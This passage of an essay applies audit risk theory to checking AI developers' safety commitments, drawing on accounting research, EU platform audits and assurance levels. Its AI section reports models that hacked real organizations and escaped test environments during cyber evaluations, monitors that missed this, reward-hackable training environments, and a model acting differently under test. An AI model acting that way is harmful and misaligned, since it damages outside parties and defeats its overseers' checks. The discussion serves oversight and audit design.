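Larger penalties can also increase audit risk. If the manager's loss on being caught rises to $1.8 million, the auditor needs to be thorough only 10 per cent of the time to keep the manager indifferent. The manager still misreports 10 per cent of the time, because that rate depends on the auditor's costs, so audit risk rises to 9 per cent. Halving the extra cost of a thorough audit, with the original penalty, would reduce misreporting to 5 per cent and audit risk to 4 per cent. Dassiou and Glycopantis reach a related result in a more elaborate game where the client can bribe the auditor. In their model, having penalties deters fraud,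 but the size of the penalties is not critical. The outcome depends more on whether the auditor's reward for exposing fraud exceeds the bribe.

*Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (Shibano, 1990) separated audit risk into a non-strategic part, from accidental errors, and a strategic part, from intentional misstatements. This is a sensible fix because tests that are good at finding mistakes may be poor at finding deception. Auditors could then keep a fixed estimate for mistakes while treating fraud as a response to their audit plans.

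Strategic models need inputs that auditors rarely have. *Discussion of Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (1990), a published response to Shibano, questioned payoffs fixed from outside the model and the assumption that the participants share common knowledge. Auditors do not know exactly what a manager would gain from fraud. In experiments based on Fellingham and Newman's game, the model matched auditors' behaviour best when the predicted outcome involved unpredictable choices, but it generally failed to predict a significant proportion of what the experimenters observed.

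These models therefore seem more useful for choosing tactics than for calculating risk. They give auditors a reason to vary which items they test and to keep the selection secret. They also give auditors a reason to be cautious about doing less work just because earlier audits found no fraud, since those audits may have deterred it. An AI model that behaved differently under test would raise a similar problem, even if its developer were honest.

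### What auditors do in practice

Auditors' intuitive judgements do not follow the formula closely. In Jiambalvo and Waller's 1984 experiment, auditors set much the same limits on the risk in their detailed tests whether or not they first broke audit risk into its parts. Their limits did not match those the formula gave from their own figures. In Daniel's 1988 study, auditors put audit risk at about 5 per cent, but multiplying their separate estimates gave about 1 per cent. Prinsloo reports that Daniel suspected the 5 per cent was a target or a familiar textbook figure rather than an assessment.

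There is better evidence that auditors recognize dependence. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess inherent and control risk in eight cases, which differed in four inherent risk factors and in the results of control tests. The two assessments had a significant positive correlation. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *The Audit Risk Model*, tested experienced auditors on the sequence of assessments they would make when planning detailed tests. Each assessment helped substantially to explain the next one.

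Dusenbury and colleagues took this as a defence of auditors who claim to use the model properly. It shows that the auditors were not treating the risks as unrelated. But neither result shows that they adjusted by the right amount, and a correlation could also arise if they counted one bad sign, such as aggressive management, towards both risks.

In a 1993 study, Waller examined about 5,000 risk assessments from 215 real audits by KPMG Peat Marwick, covering receivables, inventory and payables, and found no significant association between inherent and control risk. This seems to contradict the experiments, but the auditors had usually set control risk at the maximum, probably to avoid the work of testing controls. With so little variation in control risk, the study could hardly have revealed much of a relationship.

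Waller also compared the assessments with the misstatements that the auditors found. Higher inherent risk assessments were only weakly associated with more detected misstatements, though the link was considerably stronger for the most important assertion in each account. Auditors typically gave the other assertions the same scores as that one, even though their misstatement rates differed. They seem to have thought carefully about one assertion and copied the answer to the rest, which is a reason not to read much into a long table of separate risk scores.

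A risk assessment is useful only if it changes the audit. Mock and Wright (1999) studied the working papers for 74 manufacturing clients and found only a limited connection between assessed risks and planned tests. Auditors ran many of the same tests on very different clients and changed their programmes little over time. In *Evidential Effort and Risk Assessment in Auditing*, Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen found that preliminary risk assessments significantly affected planned procedures at one of the Big Four accounting firms. Both findings could be true if auditors make small adjustments to a standard programme, though firms may also differ.

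Auditors' risk assessments also depend on whether they use words or numbers. In 1993 Reimers, Wheeler and Dusenbury compared control risk assessments in words such as "low" and "high" with numerical ones. The numerical assessments were significantly lower than the corresponding verbal ones, and auditors agreed with each other more when they used words. Auditors who choose the same word may therefore have different probabilities in mind.

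### What the formula is still good for

Prinsloo's conclusion that the model's limitations "negate the value" of using it as an audit approach seems too harsh. Cushing and Loebbecke thought the model could help with planning if used carefully, and Aldersley defended it as a strategic basis for an audit. Auditors who want the posterior risk need a different calculation, such as the Canadian Bayesian model that *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) contrasts with the multiplied planning figure. But an auditor deciding what to do next mainly needs to know which extra work would reduce the risk most.

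The formula can help with that even when its inputs are rough, provided the auditor allows for shared failures. In the faulty-database example, 11 per cent of misstatements get past both checks. Doubling the auditor's sample might cut the auditor's miss rate for ordinary misstatements from one in nine to one in 81, but the blind spot would remain, so the combined figure would fall only to about 10 per cent. Adding a test that does not use the database, and that catches half of whatever remains, would cut it to under 6 per cent. The percentages depend on guesses, but adding the test would be better than doubling the sample over a wide range of them.

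## What the three risks correspond to at an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer's safety framework promises that "no model is released before its dangerous-capability evaluations are complete and reviewed". These evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. At the end of the year, the developer states that it kept the commitment for every model. An auditor can treat this statement like an assertion in a set of accounts and assess the same three risks.

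### What would make the statement false

The obvious case is a model that goes on sale on Monday, though its tests run until Wednesday. But the statement combines several claims, any of which could be wrong.

| How the statement could be false | A control that might prevent it | What an auditor would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| The company released a model that is missing from its list of releases | Software that refuses to serve any model not on the list | Billing or usage records to compare with the list |
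| Staff tested an earlier version of the model | A digital fingerprint of the model, taken at testing and again at release | Both fingerprints |
| Some of the planned tests crashed or never ran | A list of required tests, fixed in advance | The raw test logs as well as the summary |
| The reviewer signed without reading the results | A second reviewer, or a rule that reviewers give written reasons | Records of who opened the results and when; interviews |
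| The tests ran under different conditions from those in the report | A check of the test environment before each run | The environment itself, and ideally a repeat of the test |

The auditor also has to settle what the framework's terms mean. "Released" might or might not include a preview for ten customers, or use by the company's own staff. "Complete" might mean every test on a fixed list or whatever the team had time for. If the framework doesn't define these terms, the company can choose the reading under which it complied. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that reviews of very vague commitments could become box-ticking exercises. One of their examples is a statement Anthropic could hardly break, that it "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions.

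They also distinguish between checking compliance with a framework and checking whether the framework is adequate. A developer that completed and reviewed three easy tests would have kept the commitment, even if the tests revealed almost nothing about the model's dangers.

### Materiality without a money total

There are too few releases to set the limit as a share of releases that broke the rule, which would be the nearest equivalent to a percentage of profit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days, or about three releases a year. A single breach would be a third of the year's total, so a 5 per cent limit would allow no breaches. Releases also differ in importance. Skipping the tests on a small update to a weak model matters much less than skipping them on the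 company's most capable model yet.

One could also ask whether the missing test would have changed the decision to release, but nobody knows that until someone runs it. If the model then passes, the company will probably call the lapse harmless. A regulator or insurer that relies on the same procedure for the next model would still want to know that it let this one be released without the test.

A written list of material lapses, agreed before the audit starts, seems more practical. Some lapses would always be material, such as releasing a new flagship model with required tests unfinished, or withholding an alarming result from the reviewer. Others would matter only if they accumulated. For example, one signature dated a day late is trivial if emails show the reviewer had already approved the release, but late signatures on every release would suggest that the review is a formality.

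Percentages become useful again within a release, because a single set of evaluations can involve thousands of test runs. A company might reasonably call the evaluations complete if 1 per cent of the runs crashed, unless most of the crashes were in the hardest tasks.

### Why an early release might happen

To assess inherent risk, the auditor estimates how often the statement would be false if the company had no release procedure. Commercial pressure is the most obvious reason to expect a high figure. A rival's launch can make a week's delay expensive, and the tests come at the end of development, when earlier delays have used up the time.

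Standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI are also still nascent, according to Gomez and colleagues, so honest staff may disagree about whether a set of tests is finished. The organization changes quickly too. Gomez and colleagues note that new teams can depart from established procedures, and they cite Anthropic's doubling in size to 1,300 employees by 2025. The threats the tests are meant to cover can change within months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people using its model still closely directed operations. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

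Commitments also change. A company that revises its framework in June might comply with the new version but not the old one, so the auditor has to record which version applied to each release.

Inherent risk therefore varies between releases and between the claims in the table. A company is unlikely to leave a flagship model off its list of releases, because the release is public, but it could more easily overlook a limited preview for a few business customers. It may also test the wrong version of a model if engineers keep adjusting it until launch day.

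### The release gate on paper and in use

The main control over this commitment is the release gate. As with an invoice check, the auditor needs evidence of the gate's design and operation.

A gate can be badly designed even if staff follow it perfectly. For example, it might require approval for a named model but allow engineers to train that model further afterwards. A well-designed gate can also fail in use if the chief executive grants an exception, or if the reviewer receives a 200-page report an hour before launch and signs it anyway.

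The auditor can examine the release gate's design once, and again whenever it changes. The auditor could test it by trying to release a harmless dummy model without approval in a copy of the company's system. This would show whether the software blocks unapproved models, but not whether a senior manager could persuade someone to switch the block off. To find out how the gate worked in practice, the auditor needs evidence from each release. Access logs can help, because they record who opened the test results and who moved the model to the public servers. The logs are much less useful if the people who might bypass the gate can also edit them.

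Gomez and colleagues use the credit agency Equifax to show how far a company's practices can differ from its documentation. Equifax had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

Many large companies also have an internal audit function, a team that checks the other controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues consider how AI developers could set one up. They class release gates as governance controls, which change slowly and are relatively cheap to audit. But they argue that an audit of governance alone can fail to reflect how the technology actually works, so someone also has to check the models and the systems around them.

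They treat a yearly audit as the professional baseline, but if a developer makes three releases a year, a gate could fail three times before the next audit. For unexpected problems, they suggest rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. They also warn that outsiders may see a purely in-house team as "marking one's own homework", and favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists.

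An external auditor could assess control risk as lower if a good internal audit team had tested the gate all year. The external auditor would first have to check that team's work, preferably using some different evidence, because a second check based on the same incomplete list of releases would add little. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extended to company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks, so external auditors may not yet have much internal audit work to rely on.

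### Tests that reached real companies

Events in 2026 gave auditors good reason not to assume that control risk is low. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing. In one test, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

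The companies' ordinary controls did not reveal the problem. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. By then the earliest of the three incidents was about three months old. *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that two of the organizations were unaware of the activity until Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

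According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally only did automated reviews of a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had also hacked another company during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". An auditor shouldn't count the Anthropic and Meta incidents as independent failures, because both developers relied on the same supplier and missed the same mistake. OpenAI's case was different because its agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability (The Straits Times, *Meta AI model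 hacks another company during testing*).

None of this proves that any developer broke a release commitment. The tests may have been complete and the reviews careful. But a release gate depends on records from tests like these. A reviewer who read that a test ran without internet access would have relied on a false description, and the error could have gone uncorrected for months.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of control risk. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that involved attacks on real organizations, or about one in 23,500. This is the share of runs that ended in an attack, whereas control risk is the rate at which controls miss errors. The controls missed the error in every known case, but control risk could still be below 100 per cent, because any misconfigurations they caught would not appear among the incidents.

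Even without a figure, the incidents should affect the audit plan. If the target for audit risk is 5 per cent and inherent risk is 50 per cent, an auditor who raises their assessment of control risk from 20 to 100 per cent has to cut detection risk from 50 to 10 per cent.

Anthropic has since added controls, including software that blocks a model's actions in real time if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. It also asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. These measures could justify a lower control risk, but only from the date they started working. An auditor covering all of 2026 would have to assess the months before and after that date separately.

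Some of the new controls also have weaknesses. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. But another type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because it treated as true the model's statement that the internet was simulated. The control and the model would have made the same mistake, and shared failures like this make it unsafe to simply multiply the risks.

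The episode also affects how an auditor should assess inherent risk, because it shows how easily a company can make a wrong statement in good faith. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. After more investigation, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. An auditor who had approved the July account would have approved a statement the company later withdrew.

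### What an outside auditor could miss

Detection risk depends heavily on which failure has occurred. An auditor can compare the date of a signature with the date of a public release in a few minutes. Finding a model the company left off its list is much harder, and studying the listed models more closely will not help. The auditor would need another source, such as usage records, and the company might not provide it.

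Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched its own records. The first search missed a set of test transcripts in which the models also had internet access. The company discovered them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An outside auditor with less access should not expect to do better than Anthropic's first search. But Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing for an outside review, so even an imperfect audit may prompt a company to find its own mistakes.

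Access has varied a good deal between reviews. METR's agreement to investigate these incidents gives it transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred and allows employees to share confidential information with it. Gomez and colleagues report that when METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about the company's assumptions. This method is more likely to reveal a weak argument than a false answer.

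Time also limits what an auditor can check. METR's agreement to investigate the incidents runs for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers only four incidents. An auditor with the same eight weeks to check every commitment in a framework would have to leave many records unread. A short audit also makes it harder to observe the gate in use, since there may be no release during it.

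Few firms have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly on compliance reviews but low on AI expertise, and give specialist AI evaluation firms the opposite ratings. An accountant might confirm that all the test files exist but miss that the tests used the wrong settings, while an evaluator might notice the settings but not check whether the list of releases was complete. Homewood and colleagues suggest that firms could work together, although this can make it unclear who is responsible for the result. They also see a conflict of interest if a reviewer sells the same company other services, including model evaluations. For example, a testing firm that audited this release commitment could end up judging its own tests.

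Employees may know about problems that the records don't show, such as a reviewer who signs everything. But they may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or would lose money if a launch were delayed. Private interviews and anonymous reporting could reduce this part of detection risk, though reading more documents probably would not.

### No record to count from

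Financial auditors can use some historical data to assess inherent and control risk. Accounting firms keep records of the misstatements they found in past audits, and Waller studied 215 audits from one firm. Companies also publish restatements when they discover that earlier accounts were wrong. These records leave out errors that nobody found, but auditors can still use them to compare one type of account or company with another.

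AI developers have no comparable record. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in May 2025. If each made about three major releases a year, researchers would have only about 40 a year to study. The companies have different rules and keep changing them, and outsiders have checked few of their claims. The absence of known breaches therefore gives little reason to set inherent risk low.

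A base rate for control risk would be even harder to find, because it would require counting the errors that controls stopped as well as those they missed. Public incidents reveal some of the missed errors, but a developer would have to record its near misses to get the rest of the data.

Anthropic has published one figure that is closer to a base rate. In April 2026 it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. In these environments, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. This is a real failure rate in a known population, but it covers training tasks, so an auditor can't use it as the chance of an early release. The true rate may have been higher, since Anthropic says that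 some flawed environments escaped detection and that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings.

Without base rates, the cautious choice is to set both inherent and control risk at 100 per cent, as many financial auditors do. This avoids false precision about the company. However, detection risk at an AI developer includes considerable non-sampling risk, and the auditor has no long record from which to estimate that either.

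### How Europe audits large online platforms

The closest legal precedent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). It governs the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Auditors must analyse inherent, control and detection risk for each legal obligation before they start testing, and update the analysis if new evidence materially changes it.

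The regulation defines the terms as follows:

| Term | Meaning in the regulation |
|---|---|
| Audit risk | The risk of an incorrect opinion or conclusion about compliance, considering the other three risks |
| Inherent risk | The risk of non-compliance that comes from the service, its context and the nature of the obligation |
| Control risk | The risk that the platform's internal controls do not prevent, detect and correct a misstatement in time |
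| Detection risk | The risk that the auditor does not detect a misstatement relevant to the assessment of compliance |
| Misstatement | An intentional or unintentional omission, misrepresentation or error in what the platform reports to the auditor, or in a test environment it provides |
| Materiality threshold | The point beyond which deviations or misstatements, alone or together, would reasonably affect the audit's findings |

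These definitions do not fit together as neatly as the accounting ones. Inherent risk concerns breaking the rules, while control and detection risk concern misstatements to the auditor. A platform that broke a rule and admitted it would be non-compliant without having made a misstatement. The three risks fit together only if the auditor treats the platform's claim of compliance as the possible misstatement. Audit risk in the regulation also includes wrongly finding a platform non-compliant, which the usual formula leaves out. The regulation does not require auditors to multiply the risks.

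The definition of a misstatement would be useful in AI audits because it covers test environments. If a developer gave an auditor a safer version of its model than the one on sale, that would count as a misstatement even if every document was accurate.

Auditors must reach their conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as "high but not absolute", or explain why they cannot. They must describe their materiality threshold in words or numbers, choose samples to minimize detection risk, and justify the size of each sample. The platform must give them access to the necessary data, systems, staff and premises.

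The platform has some influence over the standard it must meet, because the auditor bases the audit criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If the platform meets them but the auditor has doubts about the benchmarks, the conclusion is "positive with comments". An auditor of an AI developer could use the same wording if the developer completed all its tests but chose easy ones.

The regulation could also help create the missing base rates. Each audit produces a conclusion for every obligation, and auditors are to consider relevant published reports on similar platforms. After several years, auditors should have a rough idea of which obligations platforms most often break, though they still won't know what earlier auditors missed.

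The first reports gave some figures, but not consistently. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 early reports by platforms and their auditors. In its audit of Snapchat, EY gave a materiality threshold of 95 per cent and an error margin of 5 per cent, for both actual and projected errors. This seems to mean that EY would accept errors in up to 5 per cent of cases, not that it was 95 per cent confident in its conclusion. A 5 per cent limit may be reasonable for late replies to users' complaints, but few people would accept it for the release of untested AI models.

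EY also published its rules for sample sizes. EY tested 25 cases if a control had operated more than 250 times, and otherwise 10 per cent of the cases, with a minimum of five. If it found exceptions in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more. A control that failed 5 per cent of the time would have more than a one-in-four chance of showing no failures in a sample of 25. For an AI developer with three or four releases a year, the minimum of five would mean checking every release.

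Other auditors disclosed less about their methods than EY. KPMG used larger samples for controls with higher risk. Deloitte said it used mathematical models to set sample sizes, but did not name the models or explain when it relied on judgement instead. Its report on Zalando did say that it tested 16 notices against a 30-day limit for replies.

Sekwenz and colleagues argue that these differences make the audits hard to compare or reproduce. They criticize even EY's relatively detailed reports for leaving out which attributes the auditors tested and how these related to particular risks. A reader may therefore learn that EY checked 25 items but not what it checked them for. The regulation requires auditors to justify their samples, but this requirement has not produced explanations that outsiders can assess.

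A sample can be misleading if it leaves out part of the population. Someone who samples only the posts still visible on a platform will miss those that moderators have removed. Similarly, an AI auditor who samples only from the developer's list of releases will miss unlisted models.

For questions that require judgement, Sekwenz and colleagues propose that at least two people assess each item using written rules, measure how often they agree, and send disagreements to an expert panel. AI auditors could do the same when deciding whether a set of evaluations was "complete". If two competent reviewers often disagreed about the same test records, the commitment would be too vague to audit, and the company would need to rewrite it before a larger sample could help.

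## Whether reasonable assurance means 95 per cent

Auditors who put a number on reasonable assurance often choose 95 per cent, which corresponds to an audit risk of 5 per cent. The general auditing standards don't specify 95 per cent, but some public auditors use it, or a figure close to it, in their own methods.

### Public auditors that use numbers

The European Court of Auditors checks how the EU spends its money. According to its *Assurance model*, audit risk is "normally 5%" in audits that provide reasonable assurance. The court subtracts this from 100 per cent and calls the result, 95 per cent, the degree of assurance.

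That 95 per cent comes partly from the control systems and partly from substantive tests, which test the transactions themselves. The auditor rates inherent risk as "high" or "not high" and control risk as low, medium or high. The court assigns a fixed percentage to each rating, and the auditor uses these percentages in the audit risk formula to calculate the allowable detection risk. In the most favourable case this is 0.05 ÷ (0.60 × 0.15), or about 56 per cent, so the substantive tests only have to provide the remaining 45 per cent or so.

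| Inherent risk | Control risk | Allowable detection risk | Confidence needed from tests | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not high (60%) | Low (15%) | 56% | 45% | 30 |
| Not high (60%) | Medium (25%) | 33% | 67% | 55 |
| Not high (60%) | High (100%) | 8% | 92% | 125 |
| High (100%) | Low (15%) | 33% | 67% | 55 |
| High (100%) | Medium (25%) | 20% | 80% | 80 |
| High (100%) | High (100%) | 5% | 95% | 150 |

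The overall target is 95 per cent in every row, although one auditor might test 30 transactions and another 150. The sample sizes fit a tolerable rate of 2 per cent. If 2 per cent of transactions were faulty, the chance of drawing 150 sound ones in a row would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5 per cent.

The court has not often been able to use the smaller samples. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Lok, 2013) lists the court's samples for seven areas of spending worth about €127 billion. Six had high inherent risk and poor controls (though some controls over farm payments were good), and their samples ranged from 150 to 180 transactions. Only administrative spending qualified for a smaller sample, of 56.

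The US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing federal agencies (GAO, 2026) gives an example of how an auditor might choose which of an agency's 100 locations to test. The agency has $100 million in assets, and the auditor wants 95 per cent assurance that misstatements do not exceed $3 million. If the auditor expects no errors, they select one dollar in every million and test the locations that hold the selected dollars.

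In another example, the auditor is testing $2.5 million of receivables and can tolerate a misstatement of $100,000, or 4 per cent. The auditor tests 25 items if the risk of material misstatement is low and 75 if it is high. GAO gives no confidence levels for these samples, but they can be calculated. If 4 per cent of the dollars were misstated, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.96²⁵, or 36 per cent, with the smaller sample and 0.96⁷⁵, or 5 per cent, with the larger. The smaller sample therefore provides about 64 per cent confidence, and the larger about 95 per cent.

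National authorities that audit EU regional funds also rely less on testing where controls are good. EU rules published on EUR-Lex describe the established practice for 2007 to 2020. The authority should sample the funded projects with a confidence level of at least 60 per cent if the system for managing the money is highly reliable, and at least 90 per cent if it is unreliable. The combined assurance from checking the system and sampling the projects has to be high, but the rules give no percentage for it.

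These minimums do not always give 95 per cent assurance overall. A test with 60 per cent confidence has a detection risk of 40 per cent, so it meets a 5 per cent audit risk only if the chance of a material misstatement before testing is at most 12.5 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.40). For a test with 90 per cent confidence, that chance can be as high as 50 per cent. An authority that gave an unreliable system no credit and used the 90 per cent minimum would have an audit risk of 10 per cent.

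An AI auditor could easily mislead readers by quoting only one of these percentages. Testing the release records with 60 per cent confidence sounds poor, but it might be enough if the auditor has good evidence that the release gate works. If the auditor reports 95 per cent confidence instead, the test sounds like reasonable assurance, even though the figure covers only the records that the auditor could sample.

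### Why 95 per cent is only a convention

The general standards leave the acceptable risk to the auditor's judgement, which is one reason not to read reasonable assurance as 95 per cent. GAO also describes reasonable assurance in words, although its examples use percentages. According to its *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025), auditors must not accept evidence that is less than persuasive. Two auditors could follow this rule and still disagree about whether a 5 per cent risk was low enough.

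People who use numbers don't all use the same one. Lok puts reasonable assurance "in practice between 90%-99%" and limited assurance above 50 per cent but never more than 90. This is one presenter's account of practice, but under these ranges one auditor offering reasonable assurance could be taking ten times as much risk as another. Limited assurance could mean anything from a 10 per cent risk to almost 50.

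Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power also use the term. A one-in-twenty chance of approving a wrong set of farm payments may be acceptable, but that doesn't make the same chance acceptable for a claim about a reactor, or about an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The European Court of Auditors' 95 per cent also depends on the accuracy of the percentages used to calculate it. If controls that the auditor rated as low risk miss 30 per cent of material misstatements instead of 15, audit risk in the first row of the table is 10 per cent instead of 5.

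The court allows for some of this uncertainty. It calls the table indicative and requires some substantive testing even where controls are excellent. If the auditor can't reach 95 per cent, the court requires more evidence from other sources or a narrower conclusion. The same rule would suit AI audits. An auditor who could check a developer's public releases but not its internal models could limit the conclusion to those releases, instead of giving a vaguer one about the whole company.

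It seems fair, then, to treat 95 per cent as a common planning target for reasonable assurance. The auditor designs the work so that audit risk would be about 5 per cent if the assessments of the company were right and the tests worked as intended. This is a weaker claim than saying that 95 per cent of such audits turn out to be right.

### What inspections can tell us

One way to test whether reasonable assurance means 95 per cent would be to check finished audits and count the wrong opinions. The closest thing to this in the United States is the PCAOB's inspection programme. Every year, inspectors review a selection of each large firm's audits and identify those in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence.

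Inspectors found such deficiencies in 26 per cent of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audits they reviewed in both 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Smaller firms did much worse, with 2025 rates of 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). The PCAOB reported that the rate across all the firms it inspected fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 39 per cent in 2024.

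A rate of 26 per cent does not mean that 26 per cent of the opinions were wrong. An auditor might fail to test a company's inventory properly and still approve accounts with a correct inventory figure. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors found deficiencies in eight of 64 audits but classified none of the opinions as incorrect. The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in three of Deloitte's 64 audits and likewise warned that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are materially misstated.

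But finding no incorrect opinions at KPMG doesn't show that the firm's audit risk was below 5 per cent. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but have no direct access to the company's books or managers, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong. They classify an opinion as incorrect only if the inspection leads the company to restate its accounts, or the firm to withdraw or revise its opinion on the company's controls. Even if inspectors could identify every wrong opinion in a random sample of 64, finding none would be weak evidence. If 4.6 per cent of all opinions were wrong, a sample of 64 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none.

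The sample was not random either. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 KPMG audits because of their risk, 12 at random, and four for a team that studies particular topics. Over the three inspections from 2023 to 2025, they found deficiencies in 31 of the 139 audits chosen for risk, or 22 per cent, and in five of the other 47, or 11 per cent. The overall rate is therefore probably higher than the rate of these deficiencies across all KPMG's audits. But inspectors review only parts of each audit and may miss deficiencies elsewhere.

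The results also depend on the inspectors. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article puts the odds that the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. It estimates that earlier trends would have given a rate of 14 to 17 per cent in 2025, not 8. Its author suspects that oversight has become more lenient, because the Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, but admits that this is speculation, as the process is confidential. A different mix of audits could also explain part of the fall, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

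So the inspections can neither confirm nor refute the 95 per cent figure. They do show that firms sometimes claim reasonable assurance without having done enough work to support it, and any percentage in the audit plan is valid only if the auditor did the work.

This matters for Brundage and colleagues' proposal to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. Such a body could soon report how often AI auditors had too little evidence. To learn how often their conclusions were wrong, it would need other information, such as later incidents or full repeats of some audits.

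### Audit risk and posterior risk

Even if the auditor does all the planned work and audit risk is 5 per cent, the posterior risk (the chance that a misstatement exists when the auditor has found none) is higher. The difference depends on how likely a misstatement was before the audit.

Let R be the chance that a material misstatement has got past the company's controls, which is inherent risk multiplied by control risk. Let D be detection risk. Assume that there are no false alarms, so the auditor never reports a misstatement that does not exist. The auditor can then find nothing for two reasons. Either there is a misstatement and the auditor misses it, which has a probability of R × D, or there is no misstatement, which has a probability of 1 − R. Bayes' rule gives the share of these cases in which there is a misstatement:

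posterior risk = (R × D) ÷ (R × D + 1 − R)

If R is 50 per cent and D is 10 per cent, audit risk is 0.50 × 0.10, or 5 per cent. Posterior risk is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9 per cent. In 1,000 audits like this, 500 would involve a misstatement, and the auditors would miss 50 of them. They would also find nothing in the 500 audits without a misstatement. Of the 550 audits that found nothing, 50 would have missed a misstatement, which is about 9 per cent.

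Now suppose R is 90 per cent and D is 5.6 per cent. Audit risk is still 0.90 × 0.056, or 5 per cent, but posterior risk is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10), or 33 per cent. In 1,000 audits, 900 would involve a misstatement, and the auditors would again miss about 50. Only 100 would have no misstatement, so about 50 of the 150 audits that found nothing would be wrong.

The auditors in the second example used better tests, but it is much less reassuring when they find nothing. Both sets of auditors could truthfully report that they had planned for 95 per cent assurance.

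| Chance of misstatement before the audit | Detection risk that gives 5% audit risk | Posterior risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 20% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 75% | 6.7% | 17% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 33% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 50% |

For companies that were probably honest and careful to begin with, audit risk and posterior risk are almost the same. The difference is large when a misstatement was likely, which is also when an outsider most wants an audit.

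This calculation is easier with odds. If the auditor finds nothing, the odds of a misstatement are the earlier odds multiplied by detection risk. In the second example, the odds start at 9 to 1. Multiplying them by a detection risk of one-eighteenth (5.6 per cent) gives 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. The auditor can estimate the detection risk, and each reader can apply it to their own starting odds.

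An auditor could instead plan for a posterior risk of 5 per cent. If the starting chance of a misstatement is 50 per cent, detection risk would have to be about 5.3 per cent instead of 10. If the starting chance is 90 per cent, detection risk would have to be about 0.6 per cent instead of 5.6. For a single sample with no expected errors, the second case would require testing nearly 80 per cent more items, provided the test is good enough for a larger sample to help.

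The assumption of no false alarms can make posterior risk look slightly lower than it is. If the auditor wrongly objected to 20 per cent of accurate claims in the first example, the auditor would find nothing in only 400 of the 500 accurate cases, and posterior risk would rise from 9 to 11 per cent. The assumption is still reasonable for many claims about records, because a developer wrongly accused of skipping a test, for example, could produce the test logs.

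Corrections make a bigger difference. Before the report comes out, a company may fix the misstatements that an auditor finds, and Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to allow this. A developer that didn't test a model before its release can't go back and do so, but it can correct its statement by admitting that it didn't. Suppose companies correct all 850 misstatements that the auditors catch in the second example, and all 1,000 then receive clean reports. Only 50 of those reports, or 5 per cent, are wrong.

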